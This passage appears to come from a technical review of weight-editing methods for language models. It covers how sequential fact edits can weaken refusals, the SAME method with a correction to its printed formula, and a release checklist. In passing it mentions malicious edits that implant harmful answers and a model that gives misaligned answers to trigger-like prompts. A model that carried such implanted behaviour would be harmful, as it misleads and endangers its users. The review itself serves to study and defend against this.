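### How SAME works

SAME builds on AlphaEdit, which confines weight changes to directions that a sample of existing knowledge hardly uses. It extends this protection to harmful questions and also nudges every edit towards refusal:

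1. Take harmful questions from BeaverTails-30k, a public safety dataset, and give each one to the model twice. One instruction orders the model to respond, and the other tells it to refuse if the question seems harmful. Keep only the questions for which the model follows both instructions. At the last layer to be edited, record the activations xᵢ under the order to respond and yᵢ under the instruction to refuse.
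2. Fit a linear map T(x) = Ax + b from the first set to the second by minimising Σᵢ‖yᵢ − T(xᵢ)‖².
3. For any activation h, define the safety direction as d(h) = (T(h) − h) / ‖T(h) − h‖. It has length one and points from h towards the activation that T predicts for a refusal.
4. For each new fact, find the change in activation Δh that maximises log P(o\* | s, r) + α⟨Δh, d(h)⟩. The first term makes the new object likely, and the second favours changes that lean towards refusal. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.05 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.02 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.
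5. Build a projector P̃ onto the directions that two samples hardly use. One sample is 20,000 texts from Wikipedia, and the other is harmful questions that the unedited model already answers safely.
6. Find the weight change δP̃ that minimises

‖(W + δP̃)K − V‖² + ‖δP̃‖² + ‖δP̃Kₚ‖² − β⟨δP̃K, d⟩

K and V are the keys and target values of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The last term applies only in the last edited layer. With R = V − WK, the solution there is

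ΔW = (R + (β/2)d) KᵀP̃(KKᵀP̃ + KₚKₚᵀP̃ + I)⁻¹

This is AlphaEdit's formula with a broader projector and with (β/2)d added to the residual. For Llama, β is 0.5, so each target moves an extra 0.25d towards refusal. An edit about the Space Needle doesn't need this shift, but part of every edit also affects unrelated requests, and the shift should make that part favour refusal.

### A swapped formula and an ambiguous direction

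The printed solution for the linear map appears to have its input and output swapped. Wang and colleagues give it as

A = Σ(xᵢ − mₓ)(yᵢ − m_y) / Σ(yᵢ − m_y)², b = mₓ − A m_y

where mₓ and m_y are the averages of the two sets of activations. These formulas predict x from y. To predict y from x, as step 2 requires, the denominator should be Σ(xᵢ − mₓ)² and b should be m_y − A mₓ. The division also makes sense only if A scales each coordinate separately.

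The swap would reverse the method's effect. Suppose an activation has a single coordinate that averages 2 when the model complies and 5 when it refuses, with yᵢ = xᵢ + 3 for every question. The correct solution is T(x) = x + 3, so the safety direction points towards refusal. The printed solution is T(x) = x − 3, which points away from refusal. The code behind the experiments is probably correct, because adding the direction made Llama safer in the paper's tests. Anyone implementing SAME from the paper would still need the corrected formulas.

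Wang and colleagues report that the map fits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.999 on the held-out 5 percent of 3,000 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds because both activations in a pair come from the same question, and they may be so alike that x itself would predict y nearly as well. A better test would measure how much of the difference y − x the map predicts.

The direction may also encode the instruction to refuse as much as the harmfulness of the request, because the two prompts in each pair contain the same harmful question and differ only in the instruction. Researchers could check this by computing the direction from harmless questions with the same two instructions. If the result were similar, SAME would be pushing edits towards refusing in general.

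### Results with harmless edits

Wang and colleagues used SAME to make sequential CounterFact edits and measured the attack success rate after every 500 edits. Before any edits, the rate was 12.3 percent for Llama and 9.7 percent for Qwen.

| Edits | Llama: ASR | Llama: edit success | Llama: specificity | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: edit success | Qwen: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.0 | 99.8 | 78.6 | 9.1 | 99.8 | 78.6 |
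| 1,000 | 12.0 | 99.8 | 73.4 | 9.0 | 99.8 | 79.9 |
| 1,500 | 12.3 | 99.5 | 69.5 | 9.0 | 99.8 | 74.7 |
| 2,000 | 12.6 | 99.6 | 67.0 | 9.1 | 99.9 | 72.9 |
| 2,500 | 12.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 7.9 | 99.9 | 71.4 |
| 3,000 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 6.7 | 99.7 | 70.5 |
| 3,500 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 5.8 | 99.5 | 70.1 |

On Llama, SAME clearly did better than AlphaEdit, whose ASR reached 21.0 percent after 2,000 edits. With about 700 test questions, the 8.4-point gap is about twice its margin of error. SAME's 2.3-point advantage over MEMIT after 2,500 edits could be chance, and MEMIT kept more neighbouring facts intact (74.3 percent specificity against 66.8). Based on the Llama results, someone who already uses MEMIT has little reason to switch to SAME.

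Qwen's rate of unsafe answers fell from 9.7 to 5.8 percent, or about 27 fewer unsafe answers, which is more than chance would explain. Thousands of small changes in roughly the same direction may add up and make the model more cautious about everything, including the harmless requests that Wang and colleagues did not test.

SAME's advantage also disappeared on a larger model. After 1,000 harmless edits to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, ASR was 12.1 percent with SAME and 11.7 percent with AlphaEdit.

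The method takes little computing time. Setup is needed only once per model and took about 39 minutes for Qwen3-4B, with 162 seconds to fit the linear map and 2,163 seconds to build the projector. After that, 100 edits took 421 seconds, compared with 419 for AlphaEdit and 407 for MEMIT.

### Which part of SAME protects refusals

Wang and colleagues tested which components matter by removing the safety direction from the activation step, the weight step, or both. They ran these tests only on a mix of edits that was 20 percent malicious. The version with the direction removed from both steps seems to keep the broader projector.

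| Version | Llama: ASR | Qwen: ASR |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 54.1 | 53.6 |
| SAME without the direction | 42.0 | 13.3 |
| Direction in the activation step only | 43.7 | 12.0 |
| Direction in the weight step only | 39.4 | 12.7 |
| Full SAME | 31.7 | 10.6 |

On Llama, neither use of the direction helped significantly by itself, but the two together lowered ASR by about 10 points. On Qwen, SAME without the direction already removed most of the damage, and the remaining differences are within the margin of error. Using the direction also weakened the edits a little. On Llama, raising α from 0 to 0.05 reduced the share that survived rewording from 93.6 to 89.8 percent.

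The projector may explain most of SAME's advantage over AlphaEdit, but another difference between the two methods could be responsible. After 1,000 harmless CounterFact edits, Qwen's MMLU score was 0.68 with SAME and 0.47 with AlphaEdit. This gap is unexpected, because protecting more directions should make editing harder, and it suggests that the two implementations differ in some other way. Repeating the ablation with harmless edits, and adding a version whose projector covers only Wikipedia, would show whether the improvement comes from protecting harmful questions.

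*Moir* independently supports the idea that the choice of protected text matters. It reports 79.9 percent accuracy on school arithmetic after 20,000 edits with its own choice of what to preserve, compared with 10.9 percent when the protected text came from Wikipedia. A Wikipedia sample that fails to protect arithmetic may well fail to protect refusals too.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar projection for fine-tuning. It restricts every weight update to directions that have almost no effect on the model's outputs for harmful prompts, and also constrains the activations.

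One could object that SAME edits only a few layers. *Steer2Edit* (2026) argues that safety behaviour is spread across many layers, in both attention and feed-forward blocks, so editing a single layer can't control it well. This is a good reason to doubt that such an edit could create refusals in a model that lacks them. But SAME's task is easier, because the layers it doesn't edit keep whatever safety training they had.

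### Leakage through the projector

SAME's projector shares a weakness with AlphaEdit's because its null space is only approximate. *BetaEdit* explains that a large sample of keys normally has some component in every direction, so no direction is completely unused.

Suppose a protected key has a component of 0.05 along one of these supposedly free directions. If an edit adds r to the output for that direction, the protected output moves by 0.05r. A thousand edits that each added r would move it by 50r.

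BetaEdit makes two changes to limit this leakage. First, it restores the penalty on old associations that AlphaEdit had dropped, and minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₁‖(W + ΔP)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₁ and V₁ belong to the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ to the sample of existing knowledge. Second, it recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits so that it also covers the facts edited so far. The full update at step t is

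Δₜ = RₜKₜᵀPₜ(λ₂I + (KₜKₜᵀ + C)Pₜ)⁻¹

where C is λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ plus the sum of KᵢKᵢᵀ over all earlier edits, and λ₂ keeps the calculation stable.

The experiments applied facts one at a time, which damages a model more than applying them in large batches. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with BetaEdit, Llama3-8B gave the new object as its top answer 73.2 percent of the time and scored 57.4 on MMLU. With AlphaEdit, edit success on the same model had fallen to zero by 5,000 edits. Removing either of BetaEdit's two changes had the same effect on Llama3 and Qwen3 but made little difference on GPT-J.

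The paper also explains why protecting earlier edits helps preserve general ability. Without that protection, successive edits reuse the same directions and their changes add up. Protecting earlier edits provably reduces the total change to the weights, as long as the edits do not conflict. Making MEMIT more conservative, either by doubling the weight on old associations or by protecting random keys instead of earlier edits, slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but lowered edit success.

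The proof's assumption can fail when several edits concern the same subject, and *BetaEdit* names this as a limitation.

The BetaEdit experiments measured edit success and MMLU but not safety. BetaEdit's penalty could still be useful in SAME, which relies on the projector alone to protect the model's responses to harmful questions. Adding a term λ‖ΔWKₛ‖², where Kₛ holds the keys of those questions, would limit any changes the projector fails to block. Nobody appears to have tried this. Wang and colleagues' results stop at 3,500 edits, so it is unknown whether SAME's protection would last for 10,000.

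### Limits on the size of updates

Two earlier methods shrink updates without choosing what to protect. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, introduced RECT, which compares each proposed change with the weight it would alter:

δ = |ΔW / W|

RECT keeps the changes with the largest relative size (δ) and sets the others to zero, on the theory that large relative changes carry the new fact and small ones are mostly noise. When ROME made a single edit to GPT-2 XL, only 20 percent of the changes had a δ above 0.077. Keeping the top 40 percent preserved over 94 percent of edit success and generalization, and worked better than keeping a random 40 percent.

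PRUNE, from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, works on the singular values of the sum of all updates so far. If a singular value σ̂ exceeds the largest one in the original matrix, σ_max, PRUNE replaces it with

σ_max + log_a(σ̂ / σ_max)

With σ_max = 10 and logarithms to base a = 2, a value of 80 shrinks to 13, while values below 10 stay the same. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama2-7B, performance on four general tasks fell close to zero without PRUNE but stayed near the unedited model's with it.

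Neither RECT nor PRUNE is enough for long sequences of edits. In the BetaEdit experiments on Llama3-8B, edit success with RECT fell from 84 percent after 300 CounterFact edits to zero after 5,000. With PRUNE, it fell from 88 percent to zero over the same range.

Neither original paper tested safety. RECT's eight tasks and PRUNE's four cover abilities such as reasoning, summarisation and question answering. Wang and colleagues later measured attack success rate (ASR) for both methods, but only after 100 malicious edits. On Llama, ASR was 56.7 percent with RECT, 36.6 percent with PRUNE and 34.3 percent with MEMIT. This comparison is weak evidence about harmless edits, because a method that implants harmful answers well raises ASR by succeeding. It does show that limiting the size of an update does not by itself protect refusals.

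More recent editors have mostly continued to aim at general ability:

- *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) tests its editor, RLSEdit, on language understanding, MMLU, arithmetic and programming over 10,000 edits. None of these tests involves refusing a request.
- *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) sets the strength of the penalty on weight changes separately for each edit. It finds that AlphaEdit's fixed setting is close to the average of these values.
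- *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) trains the model to prefer some outputs over others as it learns new facts, and reports less degradation over about 5,000 edits. The same technique could in principle include refusals among the preferred outputs.

### Repairing safety after an edit

Another option is to edit first and restore safety afterwards. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Arithmetic* on Llama2-7B-chat after single ROME edits. They collected about 40 questions and answers that were harmless in themselves but touched on subjects such as racism, threats and conspiracy, and could make a model less safe when used as edits.

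The repair by Hazra and colleagues has two stages. First, they fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtract the original weights from the copy's weights to get a "harm vector". They keep the largest 10 percent of its entries and subtract a multiple of them from the edited layer and its two neighbours. Then, while the model is running, they add to its activations a vector that points from examples of harmful answers towards examples of safe ones.

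The table gives the ASR in percent on five sets of harmful questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Questions | Unedited | After a single edit | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.81 | 25.19 | 5.96 |
| DangerousQA | 8.50 | 13.50 | 4.00 |
| HarmfulQA | 23.99 | 25.18 | 1.12 |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.55 | 38.43 | 2.09 |
| HEx-PHI | 42.42 | 43.64 | 6.97 |

In Hazra and colleagues' tests, a single harmless edit raised the attack success rate (ASR) on all five sets. The AdvBench percentages fit a test of 520 questions, so the rise there was 28 answers, just outside the margin of error. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, 500 CounterFact edits barely changed ASR. Hazra and colleagues chose edits that were likely to cause trouble, so their result is closer to a worst case. The subject of an edit may also matter, because an edit about racism probably shares more of its key with harmful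 requests than one about the Space Needle.

The repair made the model much safer than it was before editing, so it works as additional safety training and does more than undo the edit's damage. It did not seem to make the model overcautious, since an edited model refused 16.1 percent of XSTest's safe prompts both before and after the repair. The NicheHazardQA result is unreliable because the harm vector came from the same questions. An operator would need to check that the new fact survives, because the repair alters the layer that holds it.

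### Calibrating during the edit

SoftEdit, by Qiu and colleagues, constrains a model's confidence. To teach a model a distribution over several answers, such as three diagnoses with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, it minimises three losses together:

- The first measures how far the model's probabilities for the answers are from the target, and whether the model can write each answer in full.
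- The second is Σ pᵢpⱼ‖Jᵢ − Jⱼ‖², where pᵢ is the target probability of answer i and Jᵢ describes how its probability changes as the question changes. It makes the probabilities of likely answers move together, so that the distribution carries over to similar questions.
- The third stops the distribution from spreading too far. It uses prompts that state one of the answers outright, for which the model should be certain.

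On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SoftEdit raised the match with the target distribution from 0.04 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. AlphaEdit reached only 0.38 when Qiu and colleagues gave it the same target. SoftEdit scored 0.72 on reworded questions.

SoftEdit stores each weight change separately and applies it only when a new question is close enough to the edited one. The original weights never change permanently, so damage can't build up in them as it does with MEMIT. But the selection is imperfect, and Llama's answers to unrelated questions from the same dataset changed 24 percent of the time. Harmful requests probably resemble the edited questions much less, but the main experiments did not include any, so SoftEdit's effect on refusals is unknown.

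### Checks before releasing an edited model

An operator should test the exact weights intended for release and compare them with the unedited model. A good result from an earlier run is not enough, because the same edits in a different order can do very different amounts of damage, as Anand found with AlphaEdit. The following checks each address a kind of damage that researchers have found:

1. **Track the size of the weight changes while editing.** In Ma and colleagues' experiments on Llama2-7B, the largest singular value of MEMIT's accumulated update rose from 23 after 100 edits to 935 after 200. A sudden jump is a reason to return to the last saved copy. No one has established a threshold below which refusals are safe.
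2. **Read complete answers about the edited facts, including reworded and negated questions.** An edited model can start with the new answer and then contradict it, as in the Klay Thompson example, and all nine methods that Liu and colleagues tested failed on negated statements.
3. **Measure general ability with more than one test.** MMLU hardly moved in Li and colleagues' results when 100 MEMIT edits damaged Llama2-7B's arithmetic.
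4. **Put at least 700 harmful requests to both models, without any separate safety filter.** AlphaEdit raised Llama's ASR while edit success stayed at 99 percent. The operator should sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers and nonsense, and count the questions on which the verdict changed.
5. **Put harmless requests that sound dangerous to both models.** Otherwise an operator could mistake extra caution for better judgement when ASR falls, as it did with SAME on Qwen.
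6. **Include harmful requests that mention the edited subjects or related topics.** Single edits on sensitive subjects raised ASR in Hazra and colleagues' tests.
7. **Hold ordinary conversations about the edited topics.** Dubiński and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers only when a prompt resembled its training data. Screening the edits for harmful content would not replace this check, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results with safety classifiers show.
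8. **If the model will use retrieved documents, test it with documents that contradict each other.** In Anand's study, MEMIT lowered accuracy on such a test far more than it lowered MMLU.
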